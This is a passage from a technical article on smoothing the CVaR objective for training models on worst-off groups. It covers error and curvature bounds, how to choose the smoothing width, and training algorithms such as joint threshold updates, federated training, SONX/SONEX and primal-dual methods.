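
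## How much error does smoothing add, and how wide should it be?

A larger smoothing width μ lowers the curvature of the objective, so gradient descent can take longer steps, but it also moves the objective further from the true CVaR. We can calculate both effects exactly for the piecewise quadratic, which rounds the kink with a parabola between −μ and μ.

### Error and curvature at a fixed threshold

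Write s for the smooth function that replaces the plus function. The smoothed objective is

F_μ(θ, c) = c + (1/(αK)) · Σ_g s(R_g(θ) − c)

The quadratic exceeds the plus function by at most μ/4, so the mean error over K groups is also at most μ/4. Dividing by α raises the bound to μ/(4α), or 2.5μ at α = 0.1. The error reaches this bound only if every group's loss equals the threshold c. A group whose loss is at least μ away from c adds no error.

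For the curvature, suppose the group losses have gradients no longer than G and a curvature bound B. The gradient of s(R_g − c) with respect to θ and c together is the slope s′(R_g − c) times the vector (∇R_g, −1). If the pair (θ, c) moves a distance d, this gradient changes for two reasons:

- ∇R_g changes by at most B · d. The slope s′ is at most 1, so this contributes at most B · d.
- R_g − c changes by at most √(G² + 1) · d. The slope of the quadratic therefore changes by at most √(G² + 1) · d/(2μ). This multiplies a vector no longer than √(G² + 1), which gives at most (G² + 1) · d/(2μ).

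Adding the two, averaging over the groups and dividing by α gives a curvature bound for joint training:

L = (B + (G² + 1)/(2μ))/α

With G = B = 1, α = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, L is 55, so a safe step size is 1/55. Halving μ raises L to 105 and nearly halves the safe step size.

### The least error for a given curvature

No function with curvature bound L that stays on or above the plus function can have a largest error below 1/(8L). To prove this, it is enough to look at the kink. Let f be such a function and let p be its slope at x = 0. The curvature bound limits how fast f can bend upwards, so for any t > 0

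f(−t) ≤ f(0) − p · t + L · t²/2
f(t) ≤ f(0) + p · t + L · t²/2

Since f lies above the plus function, f(−t) is at least 0 and f(t) is at least t. Rearranging gives

f(0) ≥ p · t − L · t²/2
f(0) ≥ (1 − p) · t − L · t²/2

Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2. If p ≥ 1/2, setting t = p/L in the first line gives f(0) ≥ p²/(2L) ≥ 1/(8L). If 1 − p ≥ 1/2, setting t = (1 − p)/L in the second line also gives f(0) ≥ 1/(8L). The plus function is zero at the kink, so f(0) is the error there.

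The quadratic has L = 1/(2μ) and a largest error of μ/4, which equals the limit of 1/(8L). *The Optimal Smoothings of Sublinear Functions and Convex Cones* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) proves that it is the only convex function to reach this limit. If the replacement may also go below the plus function, the limit falls to 1/(16L), and the best choice is the same quadratic moved down by μ/8, which selects the same model.

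### Training the threshold reduces the error

The bound μ/(4α) assumes that every group loss equals the threshold c, which is a poor choice of threshold. Suppose ten groups have the same loss and α = 0.1. If c equals that loss, each group belongs to the tail to degree y_g = 1/2, and these degrees sum to 5. At the best threshold, they must sum to αK = 1. Raising c by 0.8μ brings the sum down to 1 and cuts the error from 2.5μ to 0.9μ.

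The general bound follows from writing the replacement as a maximum, s(x) = max over y of y · x + μ · h(y), where h(y) is y(1 − y) for the quadratic and the entropy for softplus. Substituting this into the objective gives

F_μ = c + (1/(αK)) · Σ_g [y_g · (R_g − c) + μ · h(y_g)]

At the best threshold the y_g add up to αK, so the terms containing c cancel:

smoothed CVaR = Σ_g (y_g/(αK)) · R_g + (μ/(αK)) · Σ_g h(y_g)

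The first sum is a weighted mean of the group losses. Its weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αK), so it is at most CVaR. The second sum is the extra amount that smoothing adds. Because h is concave, the mean of the h(y_g) is at most h of the mean membership, which is α. This step is Jensen's inequality. The smoothed value therefore exceeds CVaR by at most

μ · h(α)/α

Smoothed CVaR is never below CVaR, because both smoothing functions are at or above the plus function everywhere. It exceeds CVaR by at most μ(1 − α) with the quadratic and μ · entropy(α)/α with softplus, where entropy(α) is the binary entropy. The error reaches these bounds when all losses are equal.

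| α | Quadratic, c fixed | Quadratic, best c | Softplus, c fixed | Softplus, best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50μ | 0.50μ | 1.39μ | 1.39μ |
| 0.2 | 1.25μ | 0.80μ | 3.47μ | 2.50μ |
| 0.1 | 2.50μ | 0.90μ | 6.93μ | 3.25μ |
| 0.01 | 25.0μ | 0.99μ | 69.3μ | 5.60μ |

With a trained threshold, the error from quadratic smoothing stays below μ however small the tail fraction α is, while the error from softplus grows slowly as α shrinks. Softplus has half the curvature at the same μ, which partly offsets its larger error. At equal curvature and α = 0.1, the error bound for softplus is 1.8 times the bound for the quadratic.

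In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) used Jensen's inequality in the same way to derive the softplus bound. They train models to predict unknown costs, such as travel times, for a program that then chooses a route or a portfolio.

The bound also limits how much smoothing can worsen the trained model. Let θ_μ minimise the smoothed CVaR and θ* the exact one. The exact CVaR of θ_μ is at most its smoothed CVaR, which is at most the smoothed CVaR of θ*. For the quadratic, the smoothed CVaR of θ* is at most its exact CVaR plus μ(1 − α), so the exact CVaR of θ_μ is at most μ(1 − α) above the minimum. The same holds for the Moreau envelope, because minimising it gives the same model.

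### Two published bounds that differ by a factor of 1/α

Papadaki and colleagues allow any replacement that exceeds the plus function by at most μ. They bound the error of relaxed CVaR by (1 − w) · μ/α, where w is the weight on the average. This bound holds at every threshold, but it is loose for the quadratic when the threshold is trained, because the error is then at most (1 − w)(1 − α) · μ. With α = w = 0.1, the two bounds are 9μ and 0.81μ. Choosing μ from the first bound would therefore make the smoothing about 11 times narrower than necessary and increase the curvature.

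Soma and Yoshida state an error bound of μ at every threshold, but the bound omits the factor 1/α and fails when α is small. At α = 0.1, an example whose loss equals c has an error of 2.5μ with the quadratic and 6.93μ with softplus. They then infer that the smoothed CVaR is also within μ of the exact one. This is true for the quadratic, although proving it requires the argument above. It is false for softplus whenever α is below about 0.65. The mistake affects the constants in their guarantee for repeated passes through the data, but not the 1/√n rate.

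Their curvature bound, (B + 2G²/μ)/α in the notation used here, also leaves out the 1 in G² + 1, which comes from the threshold. The bound still holds for the quadratic if G is at least 0.58, because they assume four times the quadratic's actual curvature.

### Model A with a width of 0.1

The worst-case bounds can be much larger than the actual error. In model A, the four highest group losses are 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25. The quadratic with μ = 0.1 rounds the plus function over an interval of losses 0.2 wide.

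At α = 0.2, the tail holds exactly two groups. The gap between the second- and third-worst groups is 0.30, so the rounded stretch fits inside it, and any threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 is at least 0.1 away from every loss. Groups 9 and 10 each get a weight of 0.5, the other groups get none, and the objective is 0.75, the same as without smoothing. In general, quadratic smoothing adds no error if αK is a whole number k and the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th highest losses is at least 2μ. Softplus always adds some error because its slope never reaches 0 or 1. With the same curvature bound, it gives an objective of 0.753 here.

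At α = 0.25 the memberships must add up to 2.5, which leaves half a membership to divide among groups near the threshold. The best threshold is 0.325:

| Group | Loss | Loss − c | Membership | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.575 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.275 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.30 | −0.025 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.25 | −0.075 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The exact CVaR gives group 8 all of the remaining weight, 0.20. Smoothing moves a quarter of that to group 7, whose loss is only slightly lower. This lowers the weighted mean of the losses from 0.660 to 0.6575, but the extra term adds 0.01375, so the smoothed value is 0.671. The error of 0.011 is about a seventh of the bound, μ(1 − α) = 0.075.

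### Too much smoothing restores average training

As μ grows, more groups end up on the parabola. Once they all do, each membership is (R_g − c + μ)/(2μ). The mean membership must be α, so with R̄ for the mean of the group losses,

R̄ − c + μ = 2αμ

Using this to eliminate c gives y_g = α + (R_g − R̄)/(2μ). Dividing by αK gives the weight of group g:

w_g = (1/K) · [1 + (R_g − R̄)/(2αμ)]

Only the second term in the brackets still emphasizes the worst groups. It shrinks in proportion to 1/μ, so as μ grows, every group's weight approaches 1/K, as in average training over equal groups. In model A at α = 0.25, all ten groups are on the parabola when μ is at least 0.404.

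| μ | Group 10 | Group 9 | Group 8 | Group 1 | Smoothed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.660 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.671 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.686 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.793 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.110 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 4.064 |

At μ = 5 the objective is 4.064, although no group has a loss above 0.90. Substituting the memberships into the smoothed CVaR explains why. With V for the variance of the group losses, the objective is

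R̄ + V/(4αμ) + μ(1 − α)

The last term is a constant that has no effect on training, and at μ = 5 it is 3.75. The remaining terms are the mean loss and a small penalty on the variance. The value of a widely smoothed objective is therefore a poor measure of the tail. To find a model's CVaR, it is better to compute it from the sorted losses.

The change in weights can reverse the choice of model. At α = 0.2, model B has the lower CVaR, although model A has the lower mean. The variances are 0.058 for A and 0.007 for B, so the formula gives A the lower smoothed objective once μ exceeds about 1.7. This is roughly twice the distance between A's best and worst groups, so a useful width is well below the width that reverses the choice.

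Tuning can unintentionally move the width across that range. Mandi and colleagues tuned the softplus width along with the step size and batch size. On data with rare, very high costs, the selected widths were between 0.02 and 0.1. On standard benchmark data, where decisions that were good on average also had low tail costs, they were between 1 and 10. At these larger widths, the weights were nearly equal and the method behaved much like average training.

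### A width is relative to the size of the losses

According to *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), the softplus version of CVaR, like CVaR itself, is convex, never decreases when a loss increases, and shifts by the same constant when a constant is added to every loss. The paper also shows that the softplus version approaches CVaR uniformly as the width shrinks, so one width can serve for all the loss distributions under consideration.

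Doubling every loss doubles CVaR, but it doubles the smoothed version only if the smoothing width μ doubles too. With μ fixed, doubling the losses has the same effect on the weights as halving μ.

This matters during training because losses fall. If training cuts every group loss to a tenth, a width of 0.1 has the effect that a width of 1 had at the start. In model A at α = 0.25, that would reduce group 10's weight from 0.40 to 0.22.

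One remedy is to divide each loss by the current threshold before smoothing, as Mandi and colleagues do in most of their experiments. This makes the width a fixed share of the threshold instead of a fixed amount of loss. Dividing made little difference to the tail in their tests, so they treat it as a convenience for choosing the width.

### Balancing the width against the number of steps

Suppose the losses are convex and each step uses the exact gradient over all the data. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best pair (θ, c). After T steps of size 1/L, gradient descent is within L · D²/(2T) of the lowest smoothed objective. Adding the cost of smoothing with the quadratic bounds the excess CVaR of the trained model:

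excess CVaR ≤ L · D²/(2T) + μ(1 − α)

Substituting the curvature bound and keeping the terms that depend on μ leaves

(G² + 1) · D²/(4αμT) + μ(1 − α)

The first term falls as μ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

μ = (D/2) · √((G² + 1)/(α(1 − α)T))

The best width and the error bound therefore both shrink like 1/√T. Subgradient descent on the unsmoothed objective converges at the same rate, so smoothing improves only the constant here.

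Nesterov's accelerated method changes the first term to 2L · D²/T². The same calculation now gives

μ = (D/T) · √((G² + 1)/(α(1 − α)))

Both the best width and the error shrink like 1/T. *New Computational Guarantees for Solving Convex Optimization Problems with First Order Methods* (2015) credits Nesterov with the idea of running an accelerated method on a smooth approximation. It works for many objectives with kinks, as long as the approximation's error is at most proportional to μ and its curvature is at most proportional to 1/μ.

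For example, suppose the losses are linear in θ, with G = D = 1, α = 0.2 and a target excess CVaR of 0.01. Half of the target goes to smoothing, so μ is 0.00625 for both methods.

| Method | Steps that guarantee an excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Subgradient descent, no smoothing | 410,000 |
| Gradient descent, smoothed | 80,000 |
| Accelerated method, smoothed | 566 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs can be much shorter. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) gives the same scale for convex objectives in general. To reach accuracy ε, one can replace the objective with a smooth one whose curvature is of order G²/ε, where G is the original objective's steepest slope. The accelerated method then needs on the order of 1/ε steps instead of 1/ε².

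A width that is too small does less harm than one that is too large. In the example, making the width ten times smaller raises the number of gradient descent steps needed to guarantee the target error of 0.01 from 80,000 to about 421,000. With a width above 0.0125, the smoothing term alone exceeds the target, so no number of steps can guarantee it.

The shape of the replacement also affects the number of steps. At α = 0.1, softplus with its own best width needs about 1.3 times as many accelerated steps as the quadratic. Samakhoana and Grimmer report a similar gap for the largest of n losses, which is the group DRO objective. For small target errors, their optimal smoothing reduces the number of steps by a factor of √(log n) compared with log-sum-exp, the usual smooth version of the maximum and a relative of softplus.

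With mini-batches, the guarantee of Papadaki and colleagues also includes a noise term of order 1/√T that does not depend on the smoothing width μ. A width of order 1/√T keeps the smoothing and curvature terms at that same order, so a narrower width would not improve the rate.

### Published rules for the width

Some researchers derive the width from the step size. If the step size exceeds 2/L, a step can end farther from the minimum than it began, so a given step size works only with widths above some limit. In model A at α = 0.25, with the losses fixed and a step size of 0.1 for the threshold, that limit is 0.01. With a narrower width, c jumps back and forth across 0.30, just as it does without smoothing.

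Soma and Yoshida set μ = 2M² · η for convex losses, where η is the step size and M is the length of the longest possible subgradient. Papadaki and colleagues use the same rule with a correction for the weight w. Since η shrinks like 1/√n for a fixed number of passes over n examples, μ does too. But M is large for small tails, which makes μ large. With G = D = 1, α = 0.1 and as many steps as examples, the rule gives a width of about 22/√n. For 10,000 examples the width is 0.22, more than a fifth of the losses' range of 0 to 1. A width of 0.01 would require almost five million examples.

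For losses that aren't convex, Soma and Yoshida's width μ shrinks only as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. This rate balances the two terms in their bound, one proportional to μ and the other to 1/(√μ · n^(1/4)). With G = 1 and α = 0.1, a million examples still give a width of 0.57. The guarantee behind this rule is also weak. It ensures that the objective at the trained threshold c is close to the model's own CVaR, which makes c nearly optimal for θ, but it doesn't ensure that θ has a low CVaR.

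Mandi and colleagues compare the smoothing error with the sampling error instead. Estimating CVaR from N examples has an error of order 1/√N, so they recommend a width of at most that order. A narrower width would make the objective more accurate than the data can support. With their 800 training examples, 1/√N is 0.035, which is within the range of 0.02 to 0.1 that tuning selected on the data with rare high costs.

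Chen and colleagues make the width proportional to the target accuracy ε. For CVaR, this means rounding the plus function over a range of losses about ε wide, which corresponds to μ = ε/2. They prove that if the smoothed gradient is shorter than ε, the unsmoothed gradient would also be shorter than ε if each group's loss were changed by some amount no larger than ε. The method can therefore misclassify a group as inside or outside the tail only if the group's loss is within ε of the threshold. The rule doesn't require convexity, and it is easy to interpret because ε is in the same units as the losses.

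*Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), which uses CVaR to choose what to measure in an experiment, smooths CVaR with a quadratic penalty on the weights and keeps the smoothing width fixed at a very small value. The smoothing error is therefore negligible, of order 10⁻⁵, but the gradient can change almost as abruptly as at the original kink.

The width can also change during training. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) applies CVaR to the square of a linear model's average error in each environment, such as a hospital or a day. It recommends softplus with a width that shrinks towards zero over the iterations. Early steps then benefit from low curvature, and the final objective is close to the exact CVaR. The step size has to shrink too, or the threshold jumps again. The 2015 paper on convex problems also uses a series of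 smooth approximations and restarts the accelerated method for each one.

If each stage halves the width and the accelerated method needs twice as many steps each time, all the earlier stages together take fewer steps than the last. Starting wide therefore takes less than twice as many steps as running the last stage alone, and it can take fewer if the early stages bring θ and c close to their best values.

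Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, object that classical smoothing doesn't adapt and leaves the choice of smoothing ambiguous. Their method works in rounds and pulls each group's tail membership towards its value from the previous round, where ordinary softplus would pull it towards 1/2. A group that was clearly in the tail therefore stays there unless its loss falls.

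Each round adds (R_g − c)/μ to log(y_g/(1 − y_g)). If the losses stayed fixed and all memberships started equal, k rounds with width μ would therefore give the same memberships as a single softplus smoothing with width μ/k. This means the smoothing error can vanish over the rounds without any round using a narrow width. If the losses are convex and each round is solved exactly, the error after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k with a fixed width, and it falls geometrically if the width shrinks by a constant factor each round.

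## How is the smoothed objective trained, step by step?

With a smooth function s in place of the plus function, gradient descent moves θ and the threshold c together. If every group loss is known exactly, one training step with step size η works as follows:

1. Calculate each group loss R_g(θ) and the group's membership in the tail, y_g = s′(R_g − c).
2. Move the model: θ ← θ − η · Σ_g (y_g/(αK)) · ∇R_g(θ)
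3. Move the threshold: c ← c − η · (1 − Σ_g y_g/(αK))

Both moves start from the same θ and c. The threshold stops moving when the groups' weights, y_g/(αK), add up to 1.

### The threshold on model A

This example uses model A with α = 0.2, the quadratic with μ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. θ stays fixed, so only the threshold moves, starting at c = 0.20.

| c | Sum of memberships | Slope in c | Next c |
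|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 5.6 | −1.8 | 0.380 |
| 0.380 | 2.1 | −0.05 | 0.385 |
| 0.385 | 2.075 | −0.0375 | 0.389 |

At c = 0.38, only group 8 is still on the parabola, with a membership of 0.1. From there, each step moves c a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.40, where group 8 leaves the tail completely.

A badly placed threshold also changes how far the model moves. At c = 0.20 the groups' weights add up to 2.8 instead of 1, so the step in θ can be almost three times as long as at a good threshold. At c = 1 no group has any weight, so the model stays where it is while c falls by 0.1 per step, until group 10 enters the tail.

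With plain gradient steps and α = 0.1, the threshold c can rise nine times as fast as it can fall, because the objective's slope with respect to c lies between 1 − 1/α and 1. If the losses drop quickly and η is 0.0001, a threshold left 0.1 above the tail needs about 1,000 steps to come down. A separate, larger step size for c avoids this delay.

### Mini-batches of single examples

At the sample level, the objective is an average over examples, so a random mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Soma and Yoshida use this in a mini-batch version of the algorithm described earlier. Each step averages the gradients of c + s(ℓ_i − c)/α over m examples, updates θ and c together, and then moves any value outside its allowed range back to the nearest allowed one.

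The objective's slope with respect to the threshold c is noisy because the number of tail examples varies from batch to batch. Near the best threshold and with little smoothing, the slope has a standard deviation of about √((1 − α)/(αm)), where m is the batch size. At α = 0.1 this is 0.13 for the batches of 512 that Soma and Yoshida used, and 0.53 for batches of 32. Since the average slope is close to zero there, c fluctuates unless its steps are small.

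### Data that cannot leave the hospital

FedSRCVaR, the algorithm of Papadaki and colleagues, applies the same joint update to data spread over several clients, such as hospitals. It minimises a smoothed version of relaxed CVaR, the mix of CVaR and the average loss. In each round:

1. The server sends the current θ and c to every client.
2. Each client takes τ gradient steps on θ and c, using a mini-batch of its own data.
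3. The clients send back their new θ and c, and the server averages them, weighting each client by its batch size.

Each message contains only one more number, c, than in ordinary federated training. The clients share a single threshold because the tail may be unevenly spread among them. Suppose one hospital has a loss of 0.2 on every patient, and a second hospital of equal size has a loss of 0.8 on every patient. At α = 0.5, separate thresholds would give tail means of 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5. With a shared threshold, the whole tail lies in the second hospital and CVaR is 0.8.

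Papadaki and colleagues bound the optimisation error after T rounds by a sum of four terms. Here J is the number of clients, D is the largest distance between two allowed parameter vectors, L is the curvature bound, ν is the noise in a client's gradient, and ζ is the largest difference between one client's expected gradient and the overall one. The last two columns show an example with ten clients, 10,000 rounds, α = 0.2, w = 0.1, μ = 0.05, ν = 2, ζ = 1, D = 1, and a loss whose slope and curvature are at most 1.

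| Source of error | Term | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | 2L(D² + 1)/(τT) | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| Mini-batch noise | 2ν√(D² + 1)/√(JτT) | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Smoothing | (1 − w)μ/α | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Client drift | (L(D² + 1)²/T²)^(1/3) · (5(ν²/τ)^(1/3) + 19ζ^(2/3)) | none | 0.460 |

The first term is the error that gradient descent would have with exact gradients. It grows as μ or α shrinks, because decreasing either one raises L. More clients reduce only the noise term. The smoothing term doesn't shrink with more rounds, but for the quadratic the tighter bound derived earlier reduces it to 0.036.

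Clients drift because each one moves towards its own optimum when it takes several steps alone. With one local step per round there is no drift, since averaging the clients' results is the same as averaging their gradients. Clients differ more under tail training than under average-case training. At α = 0.1 and w = 0, the objective of a hospital with no patients in the tail has a slope of 1 in the threshold c, so its steps lower c, while that of a hospital with all its patients in the tail has a slope of −9, so its steps raise c.

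Local steps are still useful when communication is slow. Ignoring constants, if ten clients take 100 million steps in total, the bound allows about ten local steps per round when their data differ strongly and about 100 when their data are alike. The bound assumes convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks. In tests on employment and intensive-care data, five or ten local steps gave worse tail performance than one when α was small, and the difference shrank as α grew.

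### Averaging the worst losses in each batch

A simpler method needs no trained threshold. It draws m examples, sorts their losses and takes a gradient step on the mean of the αm largest. Levy, Carmon and colleagues analysed this method for convex losses in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020).

The mean of the worst losses in a batch is, on average, lower than the true CVaR. Computing it amounts to minimising F over the threshold using only that batch, and the average of many separate minima is at most the minimum of the average. The size of the error depends on how the losses are distributed. The table gives the expected batch value at α = 0.1 when a tenth of the examples have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, and when losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

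| Batch size | Losses of 0 or 1 (true CVaR 1) | Evenly spread losses (true CVaR 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.950 |

With losses of 0 or 1, many small batches contain no bad example. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most of order 1/√(αm), and that losses of 0 or 1 attain this order. If the losses are spread out near the quantile, the bias shrinks like 1/m. In their image-classification experiments, the bias was negligible even with batches of ten.

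This method also smooths the cutoff between the tail and the other losses. With α = 0.1 and m = 10, it trains on the example with the highest loss in each batch. An example whose loss exceeds 80% of all losses is outside the true tail, but it has the highest loss in its batch with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The cutoff becomes sharper as the batch size increases.

Levy and colleagues also designed an estimator that removes nearly all of the bias. It takes the tail gradient of a small batch and adds a correction computed from a second batch of random size. The correction is the tail gradient of the whole second batch minus the average of the tail gradients of its two halves, scaled up because large batches are rarely drawn. On average, the result equals the tail gradient of a very large batch, but the expected number of examples grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. In practice,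 the estimator was so noisy that plain tail averaging, with a well-chosen batch size and step size, did better.

In theory, the low-bias estimator is the most efficient of the methods compared. The table shows how many example gradients each method needs to come within ε of the lowest CVaR, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It also gives values for n = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

| Method, without smoothing | Order | Example |
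|---|---|---|
| Exact tail of the whole dataset at each step | n/ε² | 10 billion |
| Learned weights for the examples | n/ε² | 10 billion |
| Joint update of θ and c | 1/(α²ε²) | 1 million |
| Low-bias estimator | 1/(αε²) | 100,000 |

No method that draws one random example at a time can improve on the last row in the worst case, even if it is given the example's loss for every θ. Therefore, no method trained on n examples can guarantee an error on new data below order 1/√(αn).

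This limit contradicts two published guarantees. Soma and Yoshida state that with mini-batches of size m, the error on new data shrinks like 1/√(mn). Papadaki and colleagues state a similar bound, which reaches order 1/n when the clients' batches together hold n examples. Neither can hold in general for large batches, because regrouping n examples doesn't add information. Soma and Yoshida's proof treats the average of m gradients as √m times shorter than a single gradient, but averaging shrinks only the noise, not the part the gradients share. Their guarantee for a single pass with one example per step doesn't rely on this argument.

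### Why noisy group losses are a problem

A mini-batch contains only a few examples from each group, so it gives a noisy estimate of the group loss. This noise averages out in average-case training, but not after the plus function is applied, because an overestimate can raise the excess over the threshold by the full error, while an underestimate can't lower it below zero.

Suppose a group's loss is exactly at the threshold and its estimate has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The true excess is zero, but the average estimated excess is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

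Smoothing reduces this bias. The slope of the quadratic changes at a rate of at most 1/(2μ), so for an error e in the estimate

s(x + e) ≤ s(x) + s′(x) · e + e²/(4μ)

The middle term averages to zero because the error does, so the bias is at most σ²/(4μ). The bias is also never more than 0.40σ, so the σ²/(4μ) limit is tighter once σ is below about 1.6μ. The following table assumes that individual losses within the group have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that μ is 0.1.

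| Examples from the group | σ | Bias, plus function | Bias, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.077 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

Halving the bias takes four times as many examples with the plus function but only about twice as many with the quadratic, once σ is small. Smoothing hardly helps when each group has four examples.

The bias also shifts weight between groups. In model A with c = 0.45, group 8 has a loss of 0.30 and belongs outside the tail. With σ = 0.25, its estimate exceeds the threshold 27% of the time, so without smoothing it gets 27% of the full weight on average. The noise in the estimate smooths the objective like the deliberate normal noise described earlier, but nobody chooses its width. Groups with more variable losses have a larger σ and are more likely to enter the tail by chance.

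If each group's loss is estimated from a single example, the estimate is just that example's loss. Training then minimises sample-level CVaR, with equal total weight for each group, rather than group-level CVaR. Using more examples per group gradually moves the objective towards group-level CVaR.

### A running estimate for each group

Hu, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, address the noise by storing a running estimate u_g of each group's loss. Their algorithm, SONX, uses the unsmoothed plus function. SONEX, by Chen and colleagues, adds smoothing and momentum. One step of SONEX works as follows:

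1. Draw B₁ of the K groups, and B₂ examples from each.
2. For each drawn group, calculate its membership y_g from the stored estimate u_g, using the slope of the Moreau envelope at u_g − c.
3. Average y_g/α times the mini-batch gradient of R_g over the drawn groups. The threshold's slope is 1 minus the average of y_g/α.
4. Mix these gradients into a running average of earlier ones, and move θ and c along it. The Adam optimiser, which also adapts the step size of each parameter, can replace this step.
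5. Update the stored estimates of the drawn groups with the new mini-batch losses.

The memberships come from estimates made before the current batch, so an unlucky draw can't push its own group into the tail. This requires storing only one number per group.

A simple update would be u_g ← (1 − r) · u_g + r · R̂_g, where R̂_g is the mini-batch loss and r is between 0 and 1. With r = 0.1 and a steady loss, this cuts the noise's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.057. But the estimate lags when the loss changes. If the loss keeps falling by 0.01 between visits, the estimate settles 0.09 too high.

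Both algorithms therefore evaluate the new examples with both the current and the previous parameters, and add a multiple of the difference in loss to u_g as a correction. Because both evaluations use the same examples, most of the noise cancels and the difference shows how much the loss has changed. The extra evaluation requires a copy of the previous parameters but no additional gradient.

In the theory, the multiple is about K/B₁ when r is small. Each group is drawn once every K/B₁ steps on average, so the multiple scales up the latest change to approximate all the changes since the group was last drawn. On a dataset of Amazon reviews with 1,252 groups, Chen and colleagues drew eight groups per step and four reviews from each, which makes K/B₁ about 157. But they tuned the multiple between 0.01 and 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't cover the settings they ran.

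### What the faster rate assumes

Chen and colleagues' ε^(−5) guarantee, mentioned earlier, is for SONEX. With the batch sizes included, the number of steps is of order

(K/(B₁√B₂)) · ε^(−5)

where ε is the target accuracy. The ε^(−6) guarantee it improved on is for SONX and has the same factor in front. If SONX uses the simple running average without the correction, Hu and colleagues prove a rate of ε^(−8), with B₂ in place of √B₂. Drawing twice as many groups halves the number of steps, while drawing twice as many examples per group reduces it by only 29%.

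Smoothing allows the improvement by letting the algorithm reuse old gradients. When curvature is bounded, a running average of recent gradients is less noisy than the current gradient and still points in nearly the right direction. Near a kink, old gradients may be misleading, so SONX takes plain subgradient steps.

Both rates assume bounded noise and a limit on how fast the loss on the sampled examples changes with θ. The rate for SONEX also assumes that the group losses have bounded curvature, while the rate for SONX allows some kinks in the losses themselves, such as those that common network layers can produce.

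The algorithms also stop at different kinds of solution. SONX finds a point close to one where some subgradient of the exact objective is nearly zero. SONEX finds a point where the gradient would be nearly zero if each group's loss were slightly different. To get a guarantee like SONX's for SONEX, Chen and colleagues assume that no group's gradient is close to a linear combination of the others'. They call this condition easy to verify and report empirical support for it, but it fails if the network fits two groups perfectly, because both groups' gradients with respect to θ are then zero.

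For Adam, the proof requires the step sizes of all parameters to stay within fixed limits. The bound grows with the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one, raised to the power 2.5, so a tenfold ratio multiplies it by 316. In the experiments, SONEX reached a lower training loss than SONX, but it used Adam while SONX used plain steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of smoothing from that of Adam.

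### Learning the weights instead

Primal-dual methods store a weight for each group. Each training step updates the model to lower Σ_g w_g · R_g and the weights to raise it. The group DRO algorithm described at the start works this way. For CVaR, each weight is also capped at 1/(αK).

One version makes the same updates, then lowers any weight above the cap to the cap and rescales the others so that the total is 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 updates on model A, the cap for α = 0.2 is 0.5. Group 10 therefore gets a weight of 0.5 instead of nearly 0.95, group 9 gets 0.43, and the other eight groups share 0.07.

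These methods avoid the bias from noisy group losses. With the weights held fixed, the objective is linear in the group losses, so errors in both directions cancel on average. The weights accumulate evidence over many steps, much like a running estimate.

The drawback is that training is slow or complicated. According to Hu and colleagues, the methods with a guarantee comparable to SONX's ε^(−6) need an inner loop at every step, and a simpler method without the loop needs ε^(−8). The analyses of these methods also ignore the computation needed to update every weight, which is small for ten groups but not for a million individual examples. At the sample level, the worst-case computation grows with n, as in the table above. Levy and colleagues note that the adaptive sampling method of Curi and colleagues, which is of this type, still did better in practice than the joint update.

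ALEXR2, a second algorithm by Chen and colleagues, learns the memberships y_g of the smoothed objective in an inner loop. Updating a membership directly is equivalent to updating a running loss estimate and taking the slope of the smooth function at that estimate, so smoothing brings the two approaches together. ALEXR2 also needs about ε^(−5) steps in total, and it allows kinks in the group losses, although its guarantee then covers only the smoothed objective. It makes better use of larger batches, since doubling the examples per group halves the number of steps, up to a point.

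*Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (Chayti and Fakhouri, 2026) keeps the exact CVaR and never differentiates the plus function. The method stores running estimates of each group's loss and gradient, and uses them to approximate each group's loss near the current θ with a linear function. It then finds the θ within a bounded region that minimizes the CVaR of these approximate losses, and moves part of the way towards it. If the region has flat sides, finding this θ is a linear program.

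For non-convex losses, the measure of the remaining error shrinks like T^(−1/4) over T steps. This measure differs from those used for SONX and SONEX, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The method suits small models with few groups, because it stores a full gradient for each group. With 1,000 groups and 100 million parameters, that would mean storing 100 billion numbers.

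## What have experiments found about the worst-off groups?

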